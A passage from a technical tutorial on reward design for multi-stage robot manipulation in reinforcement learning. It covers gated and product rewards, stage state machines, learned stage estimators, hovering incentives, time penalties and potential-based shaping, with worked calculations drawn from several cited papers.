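Rao and colleagues also tried a version in which a stage counts only once its score exceeds 0.95. For the hover score in the table above, that threshold would require the red object to be within about 2 cm of the target point, which is hardly possible unless the arm is holding the object or has already stacked it. A high threshold can therefore partly replace a grasp check, but it gives the robot no guidance within a stage until the stage is almost finished. Their robot could cope with this better than most because it explored with movement skills learned from earlier recordings.

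### Products

A product of terms is high only if every term is high. Using one assumes that all the conditions must hold at the same moment, and its typical fault is that a single zero term makes the whole reward zero, regardless of progress on the others. In the example, the product is zero before and after the knock, however close the hand gets to the block, so a robot that has not yet learned to grasp would get no more guidance from it than from a sparse reward.

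Small scores cause a milder version of the same problem. Raising one factor increases the reward in proportion to the product of the others. With three factors of 0.1 each, raising one of them by 0.1 adds only 0.001 to the reward. If the other two were 0.9, the same increase would add 0.081.

For these reasons, a product usually works better inside a stage than across the whole task. Lee and colleagues multiply grip by height in the lift term, so the arm can't earn the term by flicking the object upwards with an open gripper. In their grasp term, the factor for closing the gripper starts at 0.5 rather than zero, so the arm can earn up to half of the term just by moving close to the object. Closing the gripper adds reward only once the reach score is above 0.9, which discourages the arm from closing its fingers too early.

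A gate is a factor that can only be 0 or 1, and the designer can soften it by allowing values in between. In the lift term, the grip factor is 1 when the gripper's sensor detects an object. Without that signal, the factor can still be as high as 0.5 if the fingers are nearly closed, so a brief sensor failure lowers the reward for a lifted object, but not to zero.

### Detecting the stage with thresholds and contact sensors

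All forms except the plain sum and the smooth product need a test of which stage the robot is in. The simplest test is a threshold on a distance or height, but distances are a poor indication of whether the hand is holding anything. Contact readings help detect a grasp.

Lee and colleagues' definition of a successful stack allows a larger sideways offset in simulation, where the program knows exactly which objects touch, than on real robots. In simulation, the red object must touch the blue one but not the robot or the basket, and its centre may be up to 5 cm to the side of the blue one's. The real robots had only positions estimated from three cameras. Their definition allows 3 cm to the side, and also requires the red object to be at least 2.5 cm higher than the blue one and the gripper to be fully open. The gripper requirement substitutes for the missing contact reading, since an open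 gripper can't be holding the red object up.

Simulated contact sensors are also more complete than real ones, so a gate that depends on contact will miss any contact the real sensors don't detect. Li, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Oriented Grasping Using Reinforcement Learning with a Contextual Reward Machine*, transferred a policy from simulation to a robot hand with a force-sensing glove, whose eight sensors measured force along only one axis. When the task involved pressing on an object, the part of the hand that made contact often had no sensor, and the robot succeeded in only 60% of attempts. Moving the sensors improved pressing significantly but made the other tasks worse.

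### State machines over stages

Thresholds checked at every step don't record what happened earlier. When the right reward depends on what has already happened, the program has to keep track of the stage. A reward machine does this with a list of stages, a reward function for each stage, and a set of events that move the robot from one stage to another.

The state machine that Li, Zaman and colleagues built has an approach stage, a grasping stage and three ways for an episode to end: success, a failed grasp, or an object out of reach. The robot switches from approaching to grasping when it reaches the grasp location. Each point of contact with the object lowers the reward during the approach, because a collision could knock the object away, but raises it during the grasp. If the two contact terms were simply added together, they would partly or wholly cancel out, so here the sign of the contact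 term has to depend on the stage.

The machine also changes what the robot can do and observe. The fingers can't move during the approach, for example, so the robot doesn't waste time exploring finger movements far from the object. The robot earns a reward for reaching the grasping stage, in addition to the rewards within each stage, and this reward is larger than anything it could earn in one step of the approach.

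In 1,000 simulated grasps, the full method succeeded 95% of the time. A method that rewarded only the moves between stages reached 84%, and one that rewarded only progress within stages reached 71%. This suggests that both kinds of reward help, but the two alternatives came from other research groups and may have differed in more than their rewards. Using a different learning algorithm with the same machine lowered the success rate to 61%.

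Li and colleagues used a simpler state machine for a third CoorDex task, in which the humanoid walks to a table, picks up a cube and turns around with it. The stage number goes from 0 (approach) to 1 (grasp and lift) to 2 (turn) and never decreases within an episode. It goes from 1 to 2 only when a fingertip is within 8 cm of the cube, there is some fingertip contact, and the cube is at least 10 cm above its starting height.

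Because the stage number never decreases, a robot that drops the cube stays in stage 2, the turning stage, where the term for turning towards the target does not depend on the cube. The terms for finger contact, holding and lifting therefore remain on in this stage, so dropping the cube reduces the reward. The robot completed this task in 89% of test episodes and dropped the cube in 10%. Resets that started some episodes in later stages also helped it learn, so these results are not due to the state machine alone.

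If the reward depends on a stored stage, the policy needs that stage as an input. Otherwise two situations with identical observations can earn different rewards, and the value function can only learn their average. The CoorDex policy receives the stage number along with the other observations.

### Stage estimates learned from video

Writing a test for every stage takes time, and on a real robot the positions and contacts it needs may be hard to measure. Some recent systems instead learn to recognise the stages from video. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents STDR, which starts with 30 expert demonstrations of a task. A vision-language model divides the video of each demonstration into stages. A smaller network then learns to recognise the stage from a few recent frames, and another learns to estimate progress within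 the stage.

The reward is (k + p) / K, where K is the number of stages, k is the number of stages before the current one, and p is the estimated progress through the current stage, between 0 and 1. This again gives full credit for earlier stages. If the images look too unlike the training videos, the program resets the stage to the first one, so the robot can't earn a high reward by reaching a strange state that the network misjudges.

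The gripper takes up only a small part of the image, which makes a grasp hard to recognise. Yang and colleagues therefore added a separate network that detects stable grasps, and the stage can't advance past grasping until it detects one. They then removed this network in two simulated tasks, Pick-Place and Coffee-Push, and ran each task four times. Without it, the stage advanced based on distance alone, before the robot had secured the object, a problem they call "stage leakage". The robot often moved to the target with an empty gripper or dropped the object on the way.

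Training produced the failure in the third row of the first table. A robot with an empty gripper near the target got credit for a grasp it had never made. The researchers removed only the grasp check, so the experiment is good evidence for including one in rewards of this form. The paper shows the effect as learning curves, so its exact size is harder to judge. The check also relies on images, so it can make mistakes that a force reading would not.

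Results on three other simulated tasks suggest that grasping remains the difficult part. With STDR's learned reward, the arm succeeded in about 96% of episodes when pulling a cube and 94% when pushing one, roughly the same as with a handwritten reward that had access to exact positions. When picking the cube up, it succeeded in 63% with STDR and 96% with the handwritten reward. With a sparse reward, it succeeded in 1% or less on all three tasks.

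STDR needs new demonstrations and a new stage model for every task. *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead trains one stage estimator for many tasks. The estimator classifies about six seconds of video as one of 21 basic actions, such as picking up, folding or pouring, or as none of them, which is a fallback for uncertain cases and rare actions. The estimated action then determines which parts of another network predict how much of the task remains.

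The full system's progress estimates had a mean squared error of 0.020 on recorded demonstrations of ten tasks. The error rose to 0.026 without the specialised selection, and to 0.034 without the stage estimator as well. The system also sorted 36 robot attempts at each of two tasks into successes, partial successes and failures. Its scores correspond to 33 correct answers for folding shorts and 30 for cleaning a whiteboard, compared with 28 on each task without stage estimates.

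These errors exist in the reward before any learner exploits them. Over three rounds of training with SARM2's rewards, a real robot improved from 10 to 18 successes out of 20 on the whiteboard task, compared with 11 when it was rewarded only for success. The learned estimates were therefore accurate enough to be useful on that task, but the six misjudged attempts are a reason to measure success separately.

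### Gates that open too late

Making every condition strict to keep a robot from collecting rewards empty-handed can cause other problems. *Knowledge Capture, Adaptaion and Composition (KCAC)* (Wang and Jin, 2025) describes an example from CausalWorld, a set of simulated manipulation problems, in which a robot with three fingers must stack one block on another. In the benchmark's reward, the terms for the top block depend on a condition about the bottom one. The term for moving the top block sideways also requires that block to be higher than its goal already.

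To make the task easier, Wang and Jin started the bottom block in its correct position. The robot still learned to leave that block in place and ignore the other one. They argue that the conditions required near-perfect behaviour before the robot could earn any reward for the top block. An untrained robot that reaches for the top block may easily disturb the bottom one, and the early reward then disappears when it would be most useful. The height condition also rules out reward for a curved path that lifts the block and moves it sideways at the same time.

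The exact condition is unclear. The paper's formula switches the top-block terms on when the fingers are within 0.02 units of the bottom block, but according to its explanation, the bottom block must be within a certain distance of its goal. The formula's version would be stranger, because the robot would lose the top-block terms when it moved its fingers away from the bottom block to fetch the top one.

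Wang and Jin replaced the conditional terms with a plain weighted sum. The top block's overlap with its goal then improved greatly, although it was still not complete after 2,500 episodes. This supports the criticism but does not isolate the gates as the cause, because Wang and Jin also changed the weights in favour of the top block and removed the terms for moving the bottom one. The new reward kept a term for the bottom block's overlap with its goal, which discourages the robot from disturbing that block but does not gate the other terms.

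A designer can often loosen a gate instead of removing it. For example, the top-block reward could shrink gradually as the bottom block moves out of place. The designer could also start with a loose limit and tighten it as the robot improves, but the reward would then change during training. If a gated term stays at zero throughout early training, the gate may be too strict.

### Flickering at a threshold

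When the robot stays close to a threshold, small movements or sensor noise can also switch the stage back and forth, which makes the reward jump. The size of the jump depends on how the designer joined the stages.

In Lee and colleagues' reward, the hover stage begins when its score reaches 0.1, which gives a reward of 0.42. If the arm has already lifted the object to full height, the reward just before that was 0.40, so the jump is only 0.02. But if the arm is holding the object at a height of 6.4 cm, the lift score is 0.2 and the reward is 0.24, so moving a few millimetres across the boundary changes the reward by 0.18, nearly as much as completing a whole stage. Whenever the new stage's score rises smoothly past 0.1, the jump is (1.1 − score of the previous stage) / 5. The stack score goes straight from 0 to 1 instead, so entering that stage raises the reward by at least 0.2, from 0.6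 or less to 0.8.

Such jumps make the value function harder to learn, because almost identical states have very different rewards. One-off bonuses are even riskier, because if the program gives one each time the robot enters a stage, the robot can collect it repeatedly by stepping back and forth across the boundary.

Several remedies are available:

- Start the next stage only when the previous score is close to 1, which keeps the jump small unless the next score is all-or-nothing.
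- Use two thresholds, for example entering a stage when its score rises above 0.2 and leaving it only when the score falls below 0.05.
- Require the condition to hold for several steps. In the CoorDex fridge task, success requires the robot to keep the door open, with a fingertip on the handle, for a total of 30 steps, or half a second.
- Never let the stage number go back, as in the CoorDex task with the cube.

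The last three methods make the reward depend on the episode's history, so the policy should receive the stage or the step count as an input. If the stage number can't go back, the reward should also include terms that penalise or stop rewarding a robot that drops the object.

### Which form suits which task

A weighted sum is a sensible choice when the robot can work on all the terms at once, or when any route to the goal is acceptable, as in many pushing tasks. It is also a good fallback when the robot learns nothing from a gated reward. If the robot then earns a later term's reward in an unwanted way, the designer at least knows which term needs a gate.

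Gates work best when one clear physical condition, such as a firm grip, separates the intended behaviour from the shortcut, and the sensors can detect that condition reliably. They particularly suit carrying, opening and turning, where the condition should hold until the end.

Crediting the highest active stage has a clear advantage when a task has a fixed order and the robot must eventually undo an earlier stage, such as by letting go of a block after placing it. The designer then has to check that each stage's score includes whatever that stage depends on. In a pick-and-place task, the scores for lifting and carrying need a grasp check, and the score after release needs a check that the object is stable in its place. A state machine is better if the same event is desirable in one stage and harmful in another, or if the reward depends on something that happened earlier.

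Products are most useful within these larger forms, for conditions that have to hold at the same time. Lee and colleagues put products inside a highest-stage rule, and CoorDex puts gates inside a sum. None of these papers compares all four forms on the same task with everything else equal, so the arguments for each form are based mainly on how it treats particular states.

If no single formula handles the stages well, the designer can train a separate policy for each stage. Gudimella, Story and colleagues (2017) did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation with Concept Networks* for a stacking task like the Lego one, and a learned selector chose among the skills. They report that their method needed 22,000 steps of experience, compared with about a million for Popov and colleagues' method, though it started from existing solutions to the sub-tasks. Each skill runs until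 it meets its own end condition, so the designer still has to decide what counts as a finished grasp.

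## When staying in a stage pays more than finishing the task

To start the next stage, a robot often has to give up a reward it is already collecting. An arm holding a brick above its target position may receive a reward at every step for the grasp, which it loses when it lowers the brick and lets go. If the attempt fails, it may earn nothing for the rest of the episode. Staying in an intermediate state to keep collecting its reward is called hovering. A designer can determine when hovering earns more than finishing with a short calculation.

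### The hold-or-finish calculation

Suppose the robot earns h per step while it holds the object. An attempt to finish takes g steps, earns nothing while it lasts, and succeeds with probability p. After a success the robot earns 1 per step from then on, and after a failure it earns nothing more. With no time limit, the expected returns are:

hold: h + γh + γ²h + … = h / (1 − γ)

attempt: p × γᵍ / (1 − γ)

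The factor γᵍ appears because the success reward starts g steps later. Both returns are divided by 1 − γ, so attempting is better when

p > h / γᵍ

The values of h, g and p in this calculation and its variants are illustrative. With h = 0.5 and g = 10, the robot should attempt to finish if it succeeds more than 55% of the time at γ = 0.99, or more than 84% of the time at γ = 0.95. For the same task and reward terms, a robot that succeeds 70% of the time should therefore attempt to finish at γ = 0.99 but hold at γ = 0.95.

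Real episodes usually have a time limit. With 70 steps left and no discounting, holding earns 0.5 × 70 = 35 and attempting earns 60p on average, so the threshold for p is 35/60, or about 0.58. This threshold rises as time runs out. With 20 steps left, even an attempt that is certain to succeed earns only 10, the same as holding.

The result also depends on what the robot earns during the attempt and after a failure. The table shows the result for different values of both, again with h = 0.5, g = 10 and no time limit.

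| Reward during the attempt | Reward after a failure | Attempting is better when | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | p > h / γᵍ | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| h per step | None | p > h | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| None | h per step, as before | p > h(1/γᵍ − 1) / (1 − h) | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| h per step | h per step, as before | p > 0 | any chance | any chance |

At γ = 0.99, whether the robot can recover from a failure matters far more than whether it receives reward during the attempt. If it can pick the brick up again, it loses reward only for a short time, but if it knocks the brick off the table, it loses all future reward.

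### How ending the episode changes the choice

Many training programs end the episode at success and give a single bonus B instead of a reward at every later step. Holding is still worth h / (1 − γ), but the attempt is now worth p × γᵍ × B, so the robot should finish only if

B > h / (p × γᵍ × (1 − γ))

With h = 0.25, g = 10, γ = 0.99 and certain success, B must exceed about 27.6, which is 110 times the holding reward. If only half of the attempts succeed, it must exceed 55. The discount factor also has the opposite effect from before. The minimum bonus for certain success is about 8.4 at γ = 0.95 and about 250 at γ = 0.999, because a higher γ gives more weight to the future holding rewards that the robot would give up by finishing. Raising γ to help with a long task may therefore cause hovering.

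A time limit allows the robot to delay finishing. With 70 steps left and the same values, a reliable robot can hold for 60 steps and finish in the last 10. For any bonus between about 2.6 and 27.6, this earns more than either finishing at once or never finishing. To time the delay, the robot needs to know how many steps are left. A success reward at every step removes a reliable robot's incentive to delay, since each step of delay gains h but loses a step of the larger success reward.

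*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal et al., 2018) analysed the same effect in imitation learning, where a neural network rewards a robot for acting like an expert. Once an episode ends, the learner usually counts all later rewards as zero. If every reward before the end is positive, ending the episode means giving up reward, so the robot may move in loops near the goal. When the rewards are all negative, the robot may end the episode in any way it can find to avoid further penalties.

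Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. A second policy goes back to the first state once before finishing, so it collects the reward for the first move twice. At γ = 0.99, this detour earns less than the direct route only if the reward for the first move is below about 2% of the reward for the last one. With the fully trained network in their example, the first reward would be about 63% of the last.

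*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the effect of positive rewards survival bias and that of negative rewards termination bias. Kostrikov and colleagues addressed these biases by also learning a reward for the state after the episode ends, so that stopping no longer counts as zero by default. In a handwritten reward, a bonus of 1 / (1 − γ) for finishing serves the same purpose. It equals the discounted value of receiving 1 per step forever, which is 100 at γ = 0.99, and it restores the condition p > h / γᵍ.

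*AnyBody* (2025), a set of test tasks for robots of different shapes, includes both kinds of ending. The reaching task always runs for its full length, so that the arm has to stay at the target instead of touching it briefly. The pushing task ends when the object crosses the goal boundary. Its reward includes the negative distance from object to goal and a one-time bonus of 1.0 for success. That bonus is much smaller than 27.6, but because the distance term is negative, each further step would only lower the robot's total reward.

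### Why an unskilled robot settles for holding

Popov and colleagues' agent that would not stack its Lego brick had to cross a gap without any reward, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. They don't explain what caused the gap, but the bricks may have counted as stacked only after the arm lowered its brick below the 3 cm height required for the grasping reward.

The reward was 0.25 per step for a lifted brick and 1.0 for a stacked one. Suppose the gap lasted 10 steps and the agent reached it with 70 steps left. Holding the brick would earn 17.5, and trying to stack it would earn an average of 60p, where p is the chance of success. Trying would therefore earn more only if p were above about 0.29. An agent that succeeded in one attempt out of ten would average 6 by trying, so it would do better to hold. The trained policies almost always stacked a brick that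 started in the hand, and with that skill, trying would earn about 59.

The same reward can therefore favour stacking for a skilled agent but holding for a beginner. As with the slanted grasp, the beginner then gets too little practice at stacking to improve, so p stays low. Designers need to check that a perfect robot would earn the most by finishing, but a reward that passes this check can still keep a beginner from learning to stack.

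Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024), in *To the Max*, tested learners on rewards that always made reaching the goal the best policy. Their simplest test had five states in a row. The agent earned a reward of 1 for moving into the last state or staying there, and a smaller reward for moving into the middle state or staying there. To imitate a task in which success is rare, the researchers randomly withheld up to 90% of the moves into the last state from the learner during training. When they withheld more of these moves, a standard learner took much longer to find the best policy than one that maximised only the highest single reward in an episode.

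They then trained a simulated ball to navigate a maze, with rewards in some of the cells along the route. When the rewarded cells were further apart, standard learners tended to settle on a policy that did not reach the goal. The researchers attribute this to the ball quickly learning to stay in a rewarded cell and then too rarely coming across a better one. No move in this experiment could permanently prevent the ball from succeeding, so rarely finding the next reward was apparently enough to cause the problem. An arm that might drop its object for good has the added risk of failure.

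### Recent cases of hovering

Nouri and colleagues trained a robot arm to lift a cube. An early version of the reward depended on the cube's height at each step, and the arm learned to hold the cube partway up without completing the lift. Suppose, for illustration, that the reward at each step was the fraction of the target height reached. Holding the cube halfway up for a full 200-step episode would earn 100. Reaching the target would end the episode, so the arm would need a bonus large enough to make up for the reward lost by stopping early.

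In their work on the Reward Design Agent, Lee and colleagues report a case that is harder to interpret. A simulated arm had to pick up a charger and plug it into a socket, to within 5 mm. It gripped the charger by step 8, carried it to the socket by about step 14, and then hovered in front of the socket until the episode ended at step 200. The position reward levelled off at about 0.72 per step. Including the rewards for grip, height and angle, the arm earned about 2.7 per step, but it never collected the success bonus of 10.

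If success ended the episode, hovering for four steps would have earned more than the success bonus, so staying was the better strategy. If the episode continued after success, an inserted charger would have kept earning at least as much as hovering, and the arm had failed only because it hadn't learned the last movement. The AI model that reviewed the attempt attributed the failure to the guidance reward, which offered little for pushing further once the arm was close.

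The revised reward added a term that applies when the arm has gripped the charger and lined it up. Over the last centimetre, this term's value per step rises by 1.26, compared with 0.36 for the position term in the initial reward code printed for the task. The steeper rise guides the arm better, but it also gives up to 1.1 per step for hovering 6 mm from the goal, just outside the success limit. If success ends the episode, the success bonus has to increase to offset this reward. The system later solved the task, the only one of four methods to do so, though other revisions may have contributed.

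In Lee and colleagues' box-pushing task, the humanoid pushed the box close to its destination and then stood pressed against the box from about step 312 until the episode ended at step 499. The box never came within the required 10 cm of the destination. Success would have ended the episode. The initial reward code gives a bonus of 8 for success, and the other terms can total up to 1.1 per step, so eight steps of good posture and contact near the destination could earn more reward than finishing.

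Rewarding progress instead of position does not always prevent hovering. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to estimate from camera images the fraction of a task a robot has completed. An obvious reward is the change in this estimate from one step to the next. They show that, with discounting, maximising this reward amounts to maximising a per-step reward proportional to the estimate itself. A robot that has reached 0.9 would gain 0.1 by finishing and lose 0.9 if a failure took it back to the start. If this is its only reward, it should try to finish only when it expects to succeed more than 90% of the time.

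The corrected form of the reward discounts the new estimate before subtracting the old one. Removing the correction lowered the average success rate on three real-robot tasks from 85.0% to 41.3%. Without it, the robot learned to reach states that were nearly good enough and then stopped making progress.

### Changing what the robot earns for success

The most direct way to fix an unrewarded gap is to keep rewarding the robot while it attempts the next stage. In the table of thresholds, this lowers the required success rate from 0.84 to 0.50 at γ = 0.95. Rewarding the highest active stage has the same effect if the stages join without a gap. However, this fix also gives the robot a new place to hover. Popov and colleagues' full composite reward rises from 0.25 towards 0.5 as the brick nears its place, so an arm that stops just short of stacking has twice as much reward to lose. The fix therefore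 works only if little of the gap remains. With 70 steps left and a holding reward of 0.5, the required success rate is 0.58 for a gap of ten steps and 0.51 for a gap of two.

A success reward at every step replaces the stage reward that the robot gives up by finishing the task. It also encourages the robot to keep the object in place, which a one-time bonus does not. However, the episode has to continue after success, so the robot spends part of its training time standing still. The robot may also keep moving within the target region if the reward does not require it to stop.

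*Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses* (2026) combines the two kinds of reward in a task where a robot hand moves an object to a given position and angle. The hand earns a reward for every step it stays in the target region, and a single bonus the first time it meets the goal condition for 20 steps in a row, so it can't earn the bonus by just passing through the target.

Raising the bonus is the easiest change, but how large it must be depends on the robot's skill. With the values used for the 27.6 figure, a robot that succeeds in 5% of attempts early in training would need a bonus of more than 550. Such a large, rare bonus can make the value estimates unstable. Kostrikov and colleagues found that adding the end state's entire future value to the last step, as this kind of bonus does, was much less stable in practice than letting the learner build up the value step by step.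 Their reward also changed during training, which may have caused part of the instability.

When a completion bonus dominates the return, how the agent finishes the task also matters less. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* argues that if most of the expected return comes from a learned end-state reward, the agent may not distinguish the expert's behaviour from other behaviour that ends the episode in the same way.

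### Charging for time

A time penalty subtracts a fixed amount at every step until the robot finishes. In the bonus example, a penalty of 0.25 per step would cancel the holding reward, and the minimum bonus would fall from 27.6 to about 2.6. But this works only if success ends the episode or stops the penalty. When every episode has the same length, subtracting a constant from every step lowers all returns equally, without changing their ranking. Veviurko and colleagues subtracted 1 per step from their standard learners' rewards in the maze, where episodes always lasted 1,000 steps. The learners still got stuck when the rewarded cells were far apart.

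Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, tested a time penalty as the only reward. A simulated two-joint arm received −1 per step until its fingertip came almost to rest on a target, which ended the episode. They compared this with two other rewards, both used in episodes of fixed length. One gave 1 per step inside the target and 0 elsewhere, and the other also subtracted the distance to the target while the fingertip was outside it. They trained 30 policies with each reward.

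The policies trained with the time penalty reached the target about three times as fast as the others in the easy version of the task and twice as fast in the hard one. They also stayed on it longer in the final tests. The other policies had trouble stopping at the target, which neither of their rewards required. Learning with the time penalty was slower and more erratic, though, because every step receives the same penalty until the arm happens to reach the target.

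Vasan and colleagues therefore recommend counting how often the untrained policy reaches the goal, and consider an average of 10 times in 20,000 steps enough. With a time limit chosen by this rule, four real robots learned reaching tasks from camera images within two to three hours. An untrained arm will rarely complete a multi-stage task that often, so such tasks usually need a time penalty alongside the stage rewards.

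A per-step penalty can also give a quick failure a higher return than a slow success. Suppose success takes 60 steps, but knocking the object off the table ends the episode after 20. At −1 per step, the return is −20 for the failure and −60 for the success. Vasan and colleagues avoided a similar problem by not letting their time limit end the episode. When time ran out, the arm moved to a new starting position, the target stayed where it was, and the step penalties continued, with an extra penalty for the reset. In their example, an agent that runs out of time three times at 100 steps each, loses 20 for each reset, and then succeeds in 25 steps gets a return of −385. Knocking the object off the table should be handled the same way, or carry a penalty larger than the step penalties the robot avoids by doing it.

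### Paying for each achievement only once

Another approach is to reward the robot once, for its first grasp, instead of continuously while it holds the object. It then gets nothing more for just holding on, so any chance of a later reward makes an attempt at the next stage worthwhile. But it also loses nothing directly by dropping the object. Its only reason to hold on is the prospect of later rewards, and a robot that has never collected those rewards hasn't learned to expect them. The program also has to prevent the robot from collecting the one-off reward twice.

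Nouri and colleagues applied the idea to gradual progress. Their revised lifting reward depends on

Δ(x) = max(0, x − x_max)

where x is the current height of the cube and x_max is the greatest height so far in the episode. The arm earns 500 times Δ, in metres, while a finger pad touches the cube, and a bonus of 5 when the lift succeeds. Lifting the cube by 10 cm therefore earns about 50 in progress payments, however long it takes. An arm that stops halfway has earned 25 and gets nothing for waiting there, while the rest of the lift is worth another 25 and the bonus.

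This differs from rewarding every change in height, because the arm loses no reward when the cube slips. A robot that is nine tenths of the way to its goal can attempt the last step without risking the reward it has already earned. But the progress term does not discourage drops or guide the arm in recovering from them. If the cube slips from 6 cm to 2 cm, the arm has to lift it 4 cm before it earns anything again.

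The reward also depends on what happened earlier in the episode. Raising the cube from 4 cm to 5 cm earns a reward of 5 the first time but nothing after a slip from 6 cm, even if the arm and cube are in the same positions. The state that Nouri and colleagues list for the task includes those positions but not the greatest height so far, so the policy can't distinguish the two situations. The same problem occurs when a stage number is stored but not given to the policy. The omission probably did little harm here, because the lifting policy rarely failed and the cube's current height is also its greatest height while it is only moving upwards. It would matter more in a task with frequent slips and second attempts.

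Veviurko and colleagues' learner, which maximises the highest single reward in an episode, depends on history in the same way. In their example, which has no discounting, an agent that has already earned a reward of 6 can choose an even chance of 12 or 0, or an even chance of 9 or 7. Since the 6 still counts if the next reward is lower, the agent's best reward averages 9 with the first option and 8 with the second. An agent that reached the same state without earning anything would average 6 with the first option and 8 with the second, so it should choose the second.

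The policy therefore received the highest reward so far, adjusted for discounting, as an extra input. With this input, the ball in the maze gained nothing by staying in a rewarded cell, and the policy learned to reach the goal at every spacing tested. The method also solved two tasks in which a simulated arm pushes or slides a puck to a target, where the standard version of the same algorithm failed completely. However, an episode counted as a success if the robot reached the goal at any point. A robot that maximises its best single reward gains nothing by staying at the goal afterwards, so a task in which the object must remain in place needs a final reward that depends on the object staying there.

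## Adding guidance without changing which behaviour is best

A robot can collect an intermediate reward indefinitely by hovering or by repeating whatever earns it. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. They report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). On each lap it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

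Klassen illustrates the fault with a row of four positions leading to a goal. Each move along the row has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward then earns 2 and a move back still loses 1, so the pair earns 1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats the pair for long enough earns more than one that reaches the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every move away from the goal, the pair totals −2, as it did without the guidance.

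### Paying for changes in a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general rule behind this repair. The designer assigns every state s a potential Φ(s), usually a number that is higher the closer the state is to success. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, the program adds the shaping term

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the same discount factor as in the return. This is called potential-based shaping. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

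[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. Every later potential except the last cancels in the same way, so only the first and last potentials remain. If the potential is zero when the episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the robot did. Shaping then changes the return of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. As Klassen points out, this holds for all policies, not only the best one, so a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is also nearly optimal without it.

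Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that loops can earn shaping rewards. Single steps in a loop can earn a positive reward, and so can the whole loop. A robot that returns to state s after n steps has collected (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s), which is a small loss if the potential is positive and a small gain if it is negative. But the loop also delays all later shaping rewards by n steps. The extra discounting on those rewards exactly cancels the gain or loss, so the robot can't raise its return by looping.

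Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the task, potential-based shaping and multiplying the whole reward by a positive number are the only changes guaranteed to keep the same policy best. Another kind of shaping term may still be harmless for a particular robot, but the designer needs a separate argument to show it.

### A potential for reach, grasp and place

A potential can also track progress through stages. In one of Ng and colleagues' examples, which Klassen describes, an agent must collect four numbered flags in order and then go to a goal. The state includes the number of flags collected, n. The potential is −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5, where t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. Each flag therefore raises the potential by a fifth of t.

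The same idea works for an arm that must reach for a block, grasp it and place it. Let r be a reach score and p a place score, each between 0 and 1. The potential is r while the block is free and 2 + p while the hand holds it, so any grasp has a higher potential than a perfect reach. Success earns a task reward of 10 and ends the episode, which sets the potential to zero. The table shows a very short successful episode with γ = 0.99.

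| Step | Φ before | Φ after | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand approaches the block | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.592 |
| Hand grasps the block | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.279 |
| Arm carries the block part of the way | 2.1 | 2.6 | 0.474 |
| Arm brings the block to the goal | 2.6 | 3.0 | 0.370 |
| Hand lets go, and the episode ends in success | 3.0 | 0 | −3.000 |

After discounting, the last column adds up to −0.2, the negative of the starting potential. An episode that ends from the same state gets the −3 in the last row whether it succeeds or fails, so success keeps its full advantage of 10. Including the task reward, the return is 10 × 0.99⁴ − 0.2, or about 9.4.

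If the arm drops the block after the third step, with the hand still close to it, the potential falls from 2.6 to 0.8 and the shaping reward for that step is −1.808. Picking the block up again in the same place gives a shaping reward of 1.774. After discounting, these two rewards add up to about −0.05, which the delay to the later shaping rewards offsets exactly. The drop still lowers the return by about 0.2, as it would without shaping, because the robot receives the task reward two steps later. If the block falls off the table and the episode ends, the shaping rewards again total −0.2, and the robot loses the whole task reward.

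Unlike a bonus for every grasp, the potential gives the robot no reason to drop the block and pick it up again. It also gives no reason to hover, because an arm that holds the block still at a potential of 2.6 gets 0.99 × 2.6 − 2.6 = −0.026 per step.

If success requires the block to stay in place for several steps after release, the potential should stay at 3 for a released block at the goal. Otherwise the potential would fall to the reach score as soon as the hand opened. The best policy would be the same either way, but the robot would get misleading guidance about letting go, which it still has to learn.

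### What the guarantee requires

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes shaping as adding a potential on one step and subtracting it on the next. Nothing is subtracted after the last step, so any remaining potential stays in the return. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) adds that the robot can influence the state in which an episode ends, so this remainder can change which policy is best.

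An easy mistake is to set the potential to zero at success but not when time runs out. Suppose the arm in the example holds the block at the goal shortly before the time limit, and the learner counts no reward after the limit. Ignoring discounting over these last steps, holding on earns 3 − 3 = 0, while letting go earns 10 − 3 = 7 if it succeeds and −3 if the block is lost. The robot should therefore let go only if letting go succeeds more than 30% of the time. If the final potential is zero in every case, holding on also earns −3, so any chance of success makes letting go worthwhile.

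The final potential may be a constant other than zero if all episodes have the same length. If lengths vary, a positive constant rewards the robot for ending the episode sooner, even by failing. When a time limit only interrupts training, many learners use their value estimate for the last state in place of the missing rewards. If the estimates are accurate, that value is already lower by Φ(s_T), which cancels the final potential term left in the total reward, so setting the potential to zero as well would be a mistake.

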